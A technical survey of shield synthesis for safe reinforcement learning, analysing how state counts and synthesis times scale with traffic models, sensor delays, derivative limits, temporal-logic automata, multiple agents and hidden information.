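*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) describes shields for traffic lights. They are shields in a looser sense, because no state counts as unsafe. The shield can override a junction's controller to keep the queues balanced, but each override incurs a penalty.

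A state consists of the number of cars waiting on each of four roads and the controller's current command, which gives a green light either to north-south or to east-west traffic. Queues have no natural maximum, so the model treats every queue of k or more cars as k cars. That gives

2 · (k + 1)⁴

states. The shield minimizes the long-run average of a cost with two parts: the difference between the longest queue in each direction and a fixed charge for every override.

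Pranger and colleagues compared their method with one from 2019 that solves a game in which the controller is an adversary. Their own method estimates how likely the controller is to give each command, which turns the problem into a Markov decision process. They used a computer with an Intel Core i7-7500U processor and 7.7 GB of memory.

| Cut-off k | States (own calculation) | Game, 2019 method | Markov decision process |
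|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,250 | 1.5 s | 0.06 s |
| 6 | 4,802 | 14.3 s | 0.08 s |
| 8 | 13,122 | 377 s | 0.12 s |
| 9 | 20,000 | 632 s | 0.16 s |
| 10 | 29,282 | None within 900 s | 0.22 s |
| 20 | 388,962 | None | 3.0 s |
| 30 | 1,847,042 | None | 15.5 s |

From k = 4 to k = 9, the number of states grows 16-fold and the time for the game about 420-fold. With the newer method, from k = 15 to k = 30, the number of states grows 14-fold and the time 16-fold, which is close to linear (own calculations). The game method failed at a size that the newer method handled in a quarter of a second. Pranger and colleagues explain that the game requires alternately computing strategies for two players, while the Markov decision process requires only one strategy. However, the newer shield depends on good estimates of how the controller behaves.

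The figure of 1.8 million states calls for some caution. In one of the paper's examples, an action can have 162 outcomes. With that many outcomes per action, the largest model would have about 600 million transitions, which would hardly fit in 7.7 GB. The timed models therefore probably had fewer outcomes per action (own inference).

The models actually used were much smaller. The 2019 shields had a cut-off of 6 and stored a table of 2,592 entries, about 60 KB. This table size implies six possible values per queue, although counting from 0 to 6 gives seven (own calculation). The 2020 shields started with a cut-off of 3, or 512 states. Every 500 seconds, the program raised the cut-off for each road to the longest queue recorded there and computed a new shield. One shield ended with cut-offs of 10, 9, 14 and 4, which give 16,500 states. A cut-off of 14 on all four roads would have given 101,250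 (own calculations).

The first model was too coarse for some of the shields. It treated a queue of three cars the same as one of thirty, so it underestimated the benefit of an override. When overrides carried a high penalty, the shield started to intervene only after several updates. All the shields eventually reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller, which had been set up for different traffic.

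In a simulation of part of Helsinki, each of six junctions had its own shield. A joint model of six junctions with 512 states each would have 1.8 × 10^16 states (own calculation). Separate shields don't account for cars travelling from one junction to the next. For waiting times, this leads at worst to a poor decision, but for a safety rule involving two junctions, it could leave the same kind of gap as the separate computations for Pac-Man's ghosts (own inference).

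### Cars that see the world late

The 2023 study *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* is closer to real driving because it tested its shields in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The shields had to keep a reckless driver from hitting another car at a crossing, whatever the other car did. The model records each car's distance from the crossing, from 0 to 100 metres in steps of 2, and its speed, from 0 to 20 metres per second in steps of 1. That gives 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations per car and 1,147,041 for both (own calculation). Each car can accelerate, brake or coast, and each time step lasts half a second.

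Sensors and data transmission take time, so the shield may have only a slightly outdated position for the other car. With a delay of three steps, it has the situation from 1.5 seconds earlier and the three actions it has sent since then. It must choose an action that is safe in every situation that could have developed from these. It therefore has to store the pending actions, and with three possible actions per step, a delay of δ steps multiplies the number of states by up to 3^δ.

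The algorithm first solves the game without a delay and discards the losing states. It then repeats this for delays of one step, two steps and so on. Discarding the losing states is valid because an agent that cannot stay safe with a short delay cannot stay safe with a longer one.

| Delay | States with pending actions (own calculation) | Two cars | Car and pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.4 million | 13 s | 9 s |
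| 2 steps | 10.3 million | 48 s | 34 s |
| 3 steps | 31 million | 167 s | 119 s |

The state counts are for the two cars and exclude the discarded states. The times are for an AMD Ryzen 9 5900 with 32 GB of memory. Each extra step of delay multiplied the time by 3.5 to 3.8, a little more than the factor of three from the pending actions. The paper's worst-case bound grows much faster, as |S|^δ, where |S| is the number of states and δ is the delay in steps. For a delay of three steps, it would be about 10^18 (own calculations).

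Synthesis for the pedestrian scenario took 0.8 seconds without any delay, so the first half-second of delay made it 11 times slower. No later half-second increased the time by as large a factor.

The researchers made the model cautious by overestimating acceleration and underestimating braking power. Even so, the pedestrian game occasionally reached a state with no permitted action, which they attribute to discretization errors. At 1 metre per second, a car covers half a metre per step, a quarter of the 2-metre spacing, so the model rounds its movement heavily (own calculation). The shields still prevented all collisions in the tests.

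The definition of a collision is also crude. Under the published formula, the cars collide whenever they are equally far from the crossing, even if both are still 50 metres away. A car at full speed covers five grid positions per step, so the formula could also miss a moment between steps when two cars are equally far from the crossing (own observation). The program may handle these cases better than the formula does.

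A delay also makes the agent less effective. In a gridworld where a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 without a delay to 26.8 with a three-step delay. The shield had to keep the robot further from the child's last known position.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

Avoiding collisions is not the only safety requirement for a vehicle. Passengers can also be hurt by hard braking or by jerk, which is a sudden change in acceleration. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, add such limits to a model that records only positions. If sₜ is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, then

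speed = sₜ − sₜ₋₁,
acceleration = sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂,
jerk = sₜ − 3sₜ₋₁ + 3sₜ₋₂ − sₜ₋₃.

A speed limit depends on two consecutive positions, an acceleration limit on three and a jerk limit on four. The obvious method makes each such sequence a game state. Cano and colleagues show that the shield can store one position fewer, because the possible next position supplies the last one, and prove that in general it cannot store fewer than that. On a road with 100 positions, this reduces the game for a jerk limit from 100 million states to one million (own calculation).

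Another method solves the game for the speed limit first, removes every losing sequence, and then moves on to acceleration, then jerk. If the speed limit is 10 positions per step in either direction, at most 21 positions can follow any given one, which leaves at most 44,100 sequences of three positions instead of a million (own example). In the experiments by Cano and colleagues, synthesis took substantially less computation with both improvements than with the obvious method.

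The two-car model from 2023 avoids long sequences by storing speed as a separate variable. This is simpler when the designer knows in advance which quantities matter, but a jerk limit would require adding acceleration as another variable.

### Combining shields for a robot among unknown obstacles

In Corsi and colleagues' 2025 study, the safety rule changes whenever the robot discovers an obstacle. The coarsest grid has 400 possible obstacle positions, so preparing a shield for every combination would require 2^400 shields, or about 10^120 (own calculation). The researchers instead compute one shield per position offline and combine the relevant ones while the robot moves.

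The combined shield starts with the actions that all the relevant shields permit. However, one shield may permit only a left turn and another only a right turn, which leaves the robot without an action. The algorithm therefore removes such states and works backwards from them, as in ordinary synthesis. This step finds the kind of trap that the Pac-Man calculation missed.

If the robot's direction covers a full circle, the coarsest grid has about 8,400 cells and the finest about 35,000. Synthesizing one shield per obstacle position covers about 3.4 million cells in total on the coarsest grid and 39 million on the finest (own calculations), although none of the individual games is large. Updating the shield at runtime took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new one.

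### Robots without a state count

Grids are impractical for robots with many sensors. Dividing each of 30 inputs into ten intervals would give 10^30 cells (own calculation). Two studies therefore express the safety rule as formulas over real numbers and use a solver to find safe actions.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) tests a simple simulated agent with eight continuous inputs and a robot with nine. The shield for the simple agent took 2.69 seconds to synthesize. Running it was the larger problem, because having the solver check every action made an episode 31 to 40 times slower.

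To call the shield less often, the researchers looked for parts of the input space where the trained neural network needs no supervision. A sampling program first divides the space into regions that appear safe or unsafe. A verification program then tries to prove that the network behaves safely in each apparently safe region. The shield runs only in the remaining regions, which numbered about 60,000 before the program merged neighbouring ones. Unlike the states of a safety game, these regions describe where one particular network might make a mistake, so a newly trained network needs a new analysis.

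The proofs took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per network on a cluster with 160 processors and 448 GB of memory. Afterwards, the shield was active 29% to 45% of the time, and episodes ran 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. For the robot with nine inputs, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times. The researchers skipped the proofs for this robot to save time, so its unsupervised regions are only probably safe.

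Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, went up to 30 inputs, including 23 distance readings from a laser scanner. The robot chooses its forward speed and its turning speed, both continuous. Before deployment, a program checks whether the rules always leave at least one permitted action:

for every observation o and every shield memory h, there is an action a that satisfies the rules.

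This check replaces enumerating the states. It needs no backward computation because the rules concern the next movement and the model has no momentum. A robot that can stop at once is safe as long as its next movement is safe. For a car that needs 50 metres to brake, the rules would have to include the braking distance (own inference).

The check also found a problem that testing had missed. To prevent the robot from going round in circles, one rule forbids repeating a recent action in the same place. With 100 remembered steps and 30 groups of similar actions, 500 test episodes had no failures, but the check showed that the robot could run out of permitted actions, probably because 100 remembered actions can cover all 30 groups. The researchers then used a setting with the numbers 30 and 13, giving 30 as the number of remembered steps. The numbers seem to be swapped, since 13 remembered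 steps can't block all 30 groups (own inference).

In the tests, the collision rules reduced the collision rate of a robot without access to its laser readings from 78% to zero. Adding the rule against repetition helped it reach its target more often, but about 1% of episodes then ended in a collision. Kim and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles the sensors did not detect and suggest adding more sensors. They give no solver times but list the time needed to find a safe action as an open problem.

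The check may also reject rules that would work in practice, because it covers every conceivable observation, including those a shielded robot would never encounter.

### Three kinds of evidence

Only the studies in the first group of this table can help to estimate how many states synthesis can handle.

| Group | Study | Size | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete model | Pranger and colleagues, 2020 | Up to 1.8 million states (own calculation) | 15.5 s |
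| Discrete model | Delayed observation, two cars, 2023 | 1.1 million states, times up to 27 for pending actions (own calculation) | 13 to 167 s |
| Discrete model | Corsi and colleagues, 2025 | About 8,400 to 35,000 cells per shield, 400 to 1,100 shields (own calculation) | 1 min to 9 min 25 s, plus transitions |
| Solver on continuous states | Corsi and colleagues, 2024 | 8 inputs | 2.69 s, plus up to 2.3 h for proofs |
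| Solver on continuous states | Kim and colleagues, 2025 | 30 inputs | Not reported |
| No size reported | Alshiekh and colleagues, driving, 2017 | At most 16 input values (own estimate) | 2 s |

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) gives 10^4 states as the point where traditional synthesis often fails for agents that cannot observe the full state of their environment. This limit is consistent with the first group. The junction and the two cars have over a hundred times as many states, but apart from the delay, their shields observe everything in the model.

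## How much does a temporal specification add to the state space?

A rule about the order or timing of events can multiply the number of game states, because each state must also record the part of the past that the rule depends on. A rule about single moments adds no states. A timer multiplies the number of states by roughly the number of steps it counts, and some short formulas require more states than any computer could store. Published shields are near the bottom of this range, and the largest automaton reported in the reinforcement learning studies covered so far has 22 states.

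### From a three-second valve to a one-minute valve

A safety automaton needs separate states for two pasts if the same continuation would be safe after one and a violation after the other. "Never hit a wall" needs only one ordinary state because no two safe pasts differ in this way. The water tank's valve rule needs more, since closing the valve is a violation one second after it opened but allowed three seconds after.

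Alshiekh and colleagues write this rule in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about sequences of events. One half of it is

G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open).

G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Whenever the valve is closed and then opens, it has to stay open for two more steps.

If the valve must hold each setting for T steps, the automaton needs T states per setting. The valve has to wait in T − 1 of them and may move in the other. This makes 2T states for the two settings, so the game for a 100-litre tank has 100 · 2T + 2 states, including the two merged ones (own calculations).

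| Tank | T | Automaton states | Game states | Does a shield exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 litres | 3 | 6 | 602 | Yes |
| 100 litres | 48 | 96 | 9,602 | Yes |
| 100 litres | 60 | 120 | 12,002 | No |
| 200 litres | 60 | 120 | 24,002 | Yes |

Increasing the hold time from 3 to 60 steps makes the game 20 times larger, but it is still tiny. The 100-litre tank has no shield at T = 60 because opening the valve for a minute can add 120 litres. The agent can never safely open it, and if it never does, the tank runs dry. The longest hold time that still works is 48 seconds, so the rule becomes impossible to satisfy long before its automaton becomes too large.

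The number of states depends on the time step as well as on the rule. If the controller decides every 0.1 seconds instead of every second, one minute is 600 steps and the automaton has 1,200 states. The grid would also need smaller cells, because the water level would change by at most 0.2 litres per step and the environment player could exploit one-litre cells.

A rule with memory also gives the agent more to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that standard learning algorithms still converge with a shield, but the proof assumes that the agent observes the shield's state as well as its environment. For the one-minute valve, an agent that stores its estimates in a table could need up to 120 times as many entries (own calculation). If the rule has no memory, the agent can often do without the shield's state.

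Several rules together can add many more states than one long timer. Two valves with separate one-minute timers need 120² = 14,400 automaton states, and three need 1.7 million. Even simple rules can have this effect. If a robot may enter a room only after inspecting it from outside, the automaton must track whether each room has been inspected, and 30 rooms give 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion (own examples).

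### Short formulas with enormous automata

The valve has only one deadline at a time. Deadlines that overlap can need far more memory, as two similar rules about requests (r) and grants (g) show (own example):

- A grant follows every request within n steps: G(r → g ∨ Xg ∨ … ∨ Xⁿg). This takes n + 1 ordinary states.
- A grant follows every request exactly n steps later: G(r → Xⁿg). This takes 2ⁿ ordinary states.

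For the first rule, the automaton only has to track the oldest unanswered request, because one grant answers all of them. For the second, it has to record whether a request occurred at each of the last n steps. With n = 60, the first rule needs 61 states and the second about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, although the second formula is shorter.

The usual translation of an LTL formula into a deterministic automaton has two steps, each of which can increase the size exponentially. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which can have several runs on the same input. The second produces a deterministic one, which tracks every state those runs could have reached. In the worst case, a formula of length n therefore requires 2^(2^O(n)) states. Kupferman and Rosenberg (2010), in *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata*, proved that this bound is tight by showing that some formulas need 2^(2^Ω(n))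 states. The best earlier lower bound had √n in place of n.

This result concerns LTL in general, but safety formulas are no easier in the worst case. *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties* gives an exponential size for the nondeterministic automaton of a safety formula, but a doubly exponential size for an automaton that recognizes every finite run after which a violation is certain. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) points out that the language behind a doubly exponential lower bound is a safety language.

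*Model checking of safety properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) shows how to avoid the second exponential step in verification, where a program checks a finished system. Verification can use the nondeterministic automaton, but a game can't in general, because the agent has to act before it is known which of the automaton's guesses was right. Good-for-games automata may guess only in ways that can be resolved from the past alone. The 2017 paper proves that they don't avoid the doubly exponential size either.

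Kupferman and Rosenberg's family of formulas shows where the second exponent comes from. A run consists of words of n letters, each letter an a or a b, with the sign # between words. Then comes a $ and one last word, which must match one of the earlier words. When the $ arrives, a deterministic automaton must have recorded exactly which words have occurred. There are 2ⁿ possible words and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets of words:

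| n | Possible words | Possible sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The formula stays short because every letter comes with its position in the word as a binary number, so two words can be compared letter by letter. The published version requires the $ to appear eventually, which is not a safety rule. Allowing runs without a $ makes the formula a safety rule and leaves the number of sets unchanged (own adaptation). Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) had to correct the formulas when they implemented them in Spot, a software library for temporal logic.

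This formula is an unlikely requirement for a robot, but more plausible ones, such as "exactly n steps later" and "only rooms already inspected", already cause exponential growth.

### Hardware shields, where the rules are nearly the whole problem

The first shields were for digital circuits. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) attaches a shield to the output of a circuit, where it replaces any output that would break a rule. The model has no abstraction of the environment, since any input may arrive at any time. The game therefore consists of the specification and some bookkeeping.

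Tracking a specification after an error can take more states than the specification itself has. For example, an automaton for a traffic light at the crossing of a highway and a farm road can have one state for a green light on the highway, one for a green light on the farm road and one for red on both. If both lights turn green during the farm road's turn, the shield has to change the output, but it cannot determine which permitted output the circuit would have given without the error. It therefore tracks both possibilities, "farm road green" and "both red", until later outputs rule one out.

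In general, the shield may have to track any set of automaton states. If the automaton has |R| states and the shield may deviate from the circuit for at most k steps after an error, the game has at most

4|R| · ((k + 1) · 2^|R| + 1)

states. This is the published bound for the case in which no rule is already known to hold, as in all of the experiments.

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on rules for an ARM AMBA bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection. One rule forbids any new access until a locked burst of four transfers has finished.

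| Rules enforced | Automaton states | Input and output signals | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 6 | 0.1 s |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 9 | 7.8 s |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 8 | 65 s |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 7 | 242 s |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 10 | Over 3,600 s |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 9 | Over 3,600 s |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 9 | Over 3,600 s |

Bloem and colleagues attribute the three timeouts to the number of states and signals, but the number of states alone does not explain them. Two of the automata have 12 states, and synthesis took a tenth of a second for one but did not finish within an hour for the other.

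A 2017 extension of the work suggests another explanation for the timeouts. For the three sets of rules that timed out, no shield can guarantee recovery within any fixed number of steps. The 2015 program started with k = 1 and raised k by one after every failure, but it could not detect whether a larger k would help. It was probably searching for a shield that doesn't exist (own inference). The 2017 method accepts shields that recover only if the circuit cooperates, and synthesis for the same three sets took 45, 98 and 432 seconds on the same type of processor.

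A second experiment used ten common patterns of LTL rules. Where a pattern required something to happen eventually, Bloem and colleagues set a deadline, which turned it into a safety rule. Three of these patterns show how little the number of automaton states can reveal:

| Pattern | Deadline in steps | Automaton states | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| p happens | 256 | 259 | 33 s |
| If q ever happens, p follows | 64 | 67 | 0.37 s |
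| If q ever happens, p follows | 256 | 259 | 34 s |
| After q, p happens before r | 12 | 14 | 5.4 s |
| After q, p happens before r | 14 | 16 | 38 s |
| After q, p happens before r | 16 | 18 | 377 s |

For an automaton with 259 states, the bound allows about 10⁸¹ game states (own calculation). Synthesis took about half a minute, so almost none of the possible sets can have occurred. In the last pattern, a single error leaves many possibilities open, and each two-step extension of the deadline made synthesis seven to ten times slower.

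Shields for learning agents avoid this exponential step. They receive the agent's chosen action and only have to check whether it leads out of the winning region, so the automaton multiplies the size of the abstraction only once. The 2017 work includes a shield of this simpler type for a human operator who sends a drone between waypoints. The rule that the drone may fly only between neighbouring waypoints needs 16 states. Three more rules, which limit how long the drone may stay in certain zones or on an adversary's path, raise the total to only 23 because they depend mostly on the drone's position, which the automaton already records. Combining the first rule alone with a ten-step deadline for returning to base when the battery is low gives 115 states. Synthesis took 0.92 seconds for the four rules and 1.6 seconds for the rule with the deadline, including extra shields computed to explain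 the restrictions to the operator.

### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

For a moving vehicle, the memory can consist of entire past positions. As the traffic section explained, Cano and colleagues (August 2026) enforce limits on speed, acceleration and jerk in a model that records only positions. With a time step of one unit, the derivative of order d is

sₜ − d · sₜ₋₁ + … = Σ (−1)ⁱ · C(d, i) · sₜ₋ᵢ, for i from 0 to d,

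where C(d, i) is the binomial coefficient. It depends on d + 1 consecutive positions. Cano and colleagues also prove the converse: any rule about d + 1 consecutive positions can take the form of limits on derivatives up to order d. The method therefore covers more than smooth driving, for example a rule that demands harder braking closer to a wall.

Cano and colleagues prove that some shields need to store at least d positions. They construct a game in which the environment reveals one bit, the agent walks down a corridor of d − 1 identical cells, and the agent must then reproduce the bit. By then, a shield that stores only d − 1 positions has only corridor cells in memory, so it cannot determine the bit.

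With |S| positions and |A| actions, the direct method takes time O(|S|^(d+1) · |A|). If each position has at most B possible successors and B possible predecessors, the bound falls to O(|S| · B^d · |A|), because most sequences of positions cannot occur. For a vehicle on a 21 × 21 grid with limits up to order 5, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ sequences of five positions, but if the vehicle can reach 24 positions in one step, at most 146 million of them are possible (own calculation).

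The experiments compare the direct method, which stores d positions, with a baseline that stores d + 1 and with the iterative method, which discards losing sequences after solving each order. The vehicle drives towards a wall on a two-dimensional grid, and its movement can be off by one cell in each direction. All computations ran on a MacBook with an M2 processor, with a 60-second timeout. The table gives eight of the ten main test cases and lists the limits from speed to higher orders.

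| Grid | Limits | Baseline | Direct | Iterative | Memory, direct / iterative | Pruned at levels 3, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 × 41 | 4, 5, 7 | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s | 220 / 219 MB | 0% |
| 471 × 121 | 5, 2, 8, 10 | Timeout | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 2,465 / 956 MB | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| 541 × 121 | 5, 2, 8, 10 | Timeout | Timeout | 24.3 s | – / 883 MB | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| 541 × 121 | 6, 3, 9, 10 | Timeout | Timeout | Timeout | – | 0%, 0% |
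| 21 × 21 | 4, 4, 6, 6, 20 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s | 789 / 132 MB | 0%, 56.8%, 90.0% |
| 21 × 21 | 3, 3, 6, 10, 20 | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s | 607 / 614 MB | 0%, 0%, 58.7% |
| 31 × 21 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 20 | 4.27 s | 1.17 s | 0.295 s | 114 / 29 MB | 0%, 66.8%, 92.9% |
| 121 × 21 | 5, 2, 8, 10, 12 | 27.2 s | 3.29 s | 1.34 s | 279 / 105 MB | 85.2%, 85.4%, 84.9% |

Storing one fewer position made synthesis roughly 4 to 21 times faster in every case where the baseline finished. The iterative method's benefit depends on how much it can discard. It was up to four times faster than the direct method when the lower limits ruled out most sequences, but slightly slower in one case where they ruled out nothing until the fifth level.

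Stricter rules can therefore make synthesis easier. On the 541 × 121 grid, the iterative method finished in 24 seconds with a speed limit of 5 and an acceleration limit of 2. With limits of 6 and 3 and a vehicle that could choose larger moves, it pruned nothing and ran out of time. The cutoff was only one minute, and Cano and colleagues report that no test used too much memory before then, so the failed case might have finished if given an hour.

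The extra memory prevents violations that a simpler shield permits. In simulated drives towards the wall, a shield that limited only position and speed left an average of 2.5 violations of the acceleration limit per run. A shield with limits up to jerk still left 0.75 violations of the fourth-order limit, and one that covered all four orders left none. The added limits also made the driving slower.

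### Has a specification ever been too large?

The automata in published case studies are small, apart from patterns that researchers lengthened on purpose:

| Study | Rule | Automaton states |
|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | No collision with walls or the opponent | 1, plus error state |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | At most two consecutive steps on a bomb | 3, plus error state (own count) |
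| Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017 | Valve holds each setting for three seconds | 6, plus error state |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2026 | After a bomb, reach a medic within ten steps and stay for one more | 22 |
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | Traffic light | 3, plus error state |
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | Bus arbiter | 3 to 23 |
| Bloem and colleagues, 2015 | LTL patterns with deadlines | 2 to 259 |

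None of these studies shows a shield for a learning agent failing because its automaton was too large. The arbiter timeouts probably had another cause, and the failed vehicle test had a time limit of only one minute. This is weak evidence that specifications don't make synthesis fail, because hardly anyone has tried a difficult one. Most of the rules for Pac-Man, power converters and cars concern collisions or fixed limits, so their automata need only one ordinary state.

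Bloem and colleagues defend the choice of simple rules by arguing that a system's critical rules are usually few and often need just one state, but they offer no survey to support this. The claim seems right for rules about tanks and collisions, but doubtful for robots that have to keep track of inspected rooms or unanswered requests.

An automaton can also be small because the model's state variables already store the memory the specification needs. The oil pump in the 2023 grid study must stay off for two seconds after switching off, the same type of rule as the valve's. If the study's grid has a dimension for the time since the last switch, as its sampling times suggest, the timer is counted in the grid cells and the automaton needs only one ordinary state (own inference). The speed variable in the two-car model serves the same purpose. The game has to contain this information either way,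 so most of its state space may come from memory even when the automaton has one state.

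## What happens when agents or hidden information are added?

Every additional agent multiplies the number of states, and hidden information can make that number grow exponentially. Synthesis for an undivided system has failed with three cars in a line, and with a single robot whose position was uncertain in a model of only 401 states. Splitting the problem has cut computation times from hours to seconds, but the resulting shields forbid some safe behaviour and don't always exist.

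### Why each agent multiplies the states

If each agent can be in any of s states independently of the others, two agents have s² joint states and m agents have s^m. The number of joint actions grows in the same way. The table shows this for robots that can move in four directions or stay put on a 10 × 10 board (own calculation).

| Robots | Joint states | Joint actions | Pairs of state and action |
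|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 | 250,000 |
| 3 | 1 million | 125 | 125 million |
| 4 | 100 million | 625 | 62.5 billion |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 9.8 million | 9.8 × 10²⁶ |

The number of joint states grows with each added agent as the number of grid cells grows with each added dimension. Adding an agent also increases the number of joint actions, which adding a grid dimension need not do. A shield for several agents has to judge every joint action in every joint state, so the last column is the better measure of the work. A joint model is necessary only when the safety of one agent's move depends on what another agent does.

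In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues computed a centralised shield, which checks the joint actions of all agents, for two robots on each of four grid maps. Synthesis failed on these maps with more than two robots.

They then used factored shields, each of which covers one block of the map and considers only the robots inside it. Blocks of 3 × 3 cells were enough for the four maps, and blocks of 5 × 5 cells were enough for four agents in another environment. A 3 × 3 block with two robots has 100 joint states, since each robot is in one of nine cells or outside, and a 5 × 5 block with four agents has about 457,000 (own calculations). Synthesis took no more than two minutes for any example on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory.

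A robot can cross into the next block only if the shields on both sides allow it. Otherwise it stays where it is, which works only because standing still is safe for these robots. Waiting at borders also takes time, and the trained robots needed 4% to 17% more steps with factored shields than with a centralised one (own calculation). If all the agents gather in one block, its shield has to handle all of them at once.

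### Three cars together or one at a time

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) compares whole and split synthesis on a line of cars. An agent controls each car except the front one. Every second, the agent can accelerate or brake by 2 metres per second, or coast at the same speed. Speeds range from −10 to 20 metres per second, and every gap between cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

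The whole model contains the speeds of all the cars and the gaps between them. In the split version, each agent has its own shield, whose model contains only that agent's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between the two. The paper gives no state counts, so the table uses our estimates. These assume speeds in steps of 2 and gaps in whole metres.

| Model | Largest gap | States (own estimate) | Synthesis |
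|---|---|---|---|
| Three cars jointly | Under 200 m | 162 million | Under 3% done after 12 hours |
| Three cars jointly | Under 50 m | 9.8 million | 78 minutes |
| One car and the car ahead | Under 200 m | 51,000 | 6.5 seconds |
| One car and the car ahead | Under 50 m | 12,500 | 3 seconds |

The researchers stopped the first computation and got a centralised shield only after reducing the largest gap. For the smaller problem, splitting made synthesis about 1,560 times faster (own calculation). All the cars have the same task, so they can use the same local shield. The 6.5-second computation was therefore enough for a line of ten cars, whose joint model would have about 5 × 10³² states (own calculation).

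Their second case study is a chemical plant with ten production units. Each agent opens and closes three inlet valves and observes only a shared clock and the volume in its own tank. No tank may overflow, and the two tanks that supply consumers must not run dry. Computing the split shields took less than a second.

Brorholt and colleagues call a joint shield for the plant infeasible and did not attempt one. With only 50 levels per tank, there would be about 10¹⁷ combinations of levels. They also count nine actions per agent, but three valves that are either open or closed allow only eight. That still makes 8¹⁰, or about 1.1 billion, joint actions (own calculations).

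### What the split version proves and gives up

Simply giving each car its own shield doesn't work. A car can't stop the one behind from hitting it, and a collision brings both cars to a standstill, after which neither can control its distance from the car ahead. Each car's local game therefore has no winning region.

Assume-guarantee reasoning solves this by letting one shield rely on guarantees already proven for another. The rearmost car has no car behind it, so its shield can guarantee a safe gap without assumptions. The next car's shield may assume that its car won't be hit from behind, and so on up the line. In general, the shield for agent i may rely only on the guarantees of agents 1 to i − 1. This order prevents circular reasoning, in which two guarantees depend on each other.

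Brorholt and colleagues prove that the local shields together keep the whole system safe, provided that they all exist and always leave the system at least one permitted action. The agents don't have to communicate while running. This kind of split can err only by being too cautious, whereas the one-ghost-at-a-time computation for Pac-Man could make a hopeless position look safe.

The drawback is that someone has to find suitable guarantees and an order for them, which the researchers call an art. The split shields also forbid behaviour that is safe only if agents coordinate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) illustrates this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1, where only (1, 1) is unsafe. A joint shield permits the other three combinations. Two independent shields must both forbid 1,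 because the other agent might also choose it, so only (0, 0) remains.

If the second agent promises to always choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. Adalat and colleagues search for sets of such promises and check each set as a whole, so agents may rely on each other in a circle. In three of their six test environments, shields with promises existed for the chosen safety rule but independent shields did not.

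However, their check runs on the joint model multiplied by the automata that track the promises, so it recovers coordination but not the savings from splitting. Their version of the car example has three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps under 20, which gives fewer than 10,000 combinations of whole-number speeds and gaps (own calculation). They considered 12,001 sets of promises for this example and certified 22. The paper doesn't report how long this took.

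*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, also starts with a joint computation, the synthesis of a centralised shield. Their algorithm then divides this shield into one per agent, so the agents don't need to communicate.

Much larger systems are possible when the agents have little to coordinate. *Correct-by-Design Control Synthesis of Stochastic Multi-agent Systems* (2025) includes a test with 20 agents and 100 cells each, or 10⁴⁰ joint states (own calculation). The method computes a controller rather than a shield, and a lower bound on the probability of staying within limits on the agents' positions. Each limit applies to only one agent's position, so the task is much easier to split than collision avoidance (own inference).

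### From states to sets of states

Hidden information can cause similar growth with a single agent. If a robot's sensors don't reveal its exact position, the shield has to track every position that fits the robot's past actions and observations. Researchers call this set of possible states a belief support. After each action, the shield collects every state that could follow from one in the set and discards those that don't match the new observation.

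With hidden information, knowing which individual states are safe isn't enough. Suppose a robot stands in a row of four cells with a hole at each end and must move one cell left or right at every step. It can safely move right from the leftmost cell and left from the rightmost cell. But if it can't tell which of these two cells it is in, either move could lead into a hole. The game therefore has to treat the set of the two outer cells as losing, even though each cell is safe on its own (own example).

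A model with s states has 2^s − 1 such non-empty sets, which is over a thousand for ten states and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Observations reduce the number. If a hundred states divide into ten groups of ten, and the robot always observes which group it is in, at most 10,230 sets remain. With two groups of fifty, the limit is still about 2 × 10¹⁵ (own calculations). The delayed sensors in the driving study were a milder case, because the shield only had to store a few recent actions.

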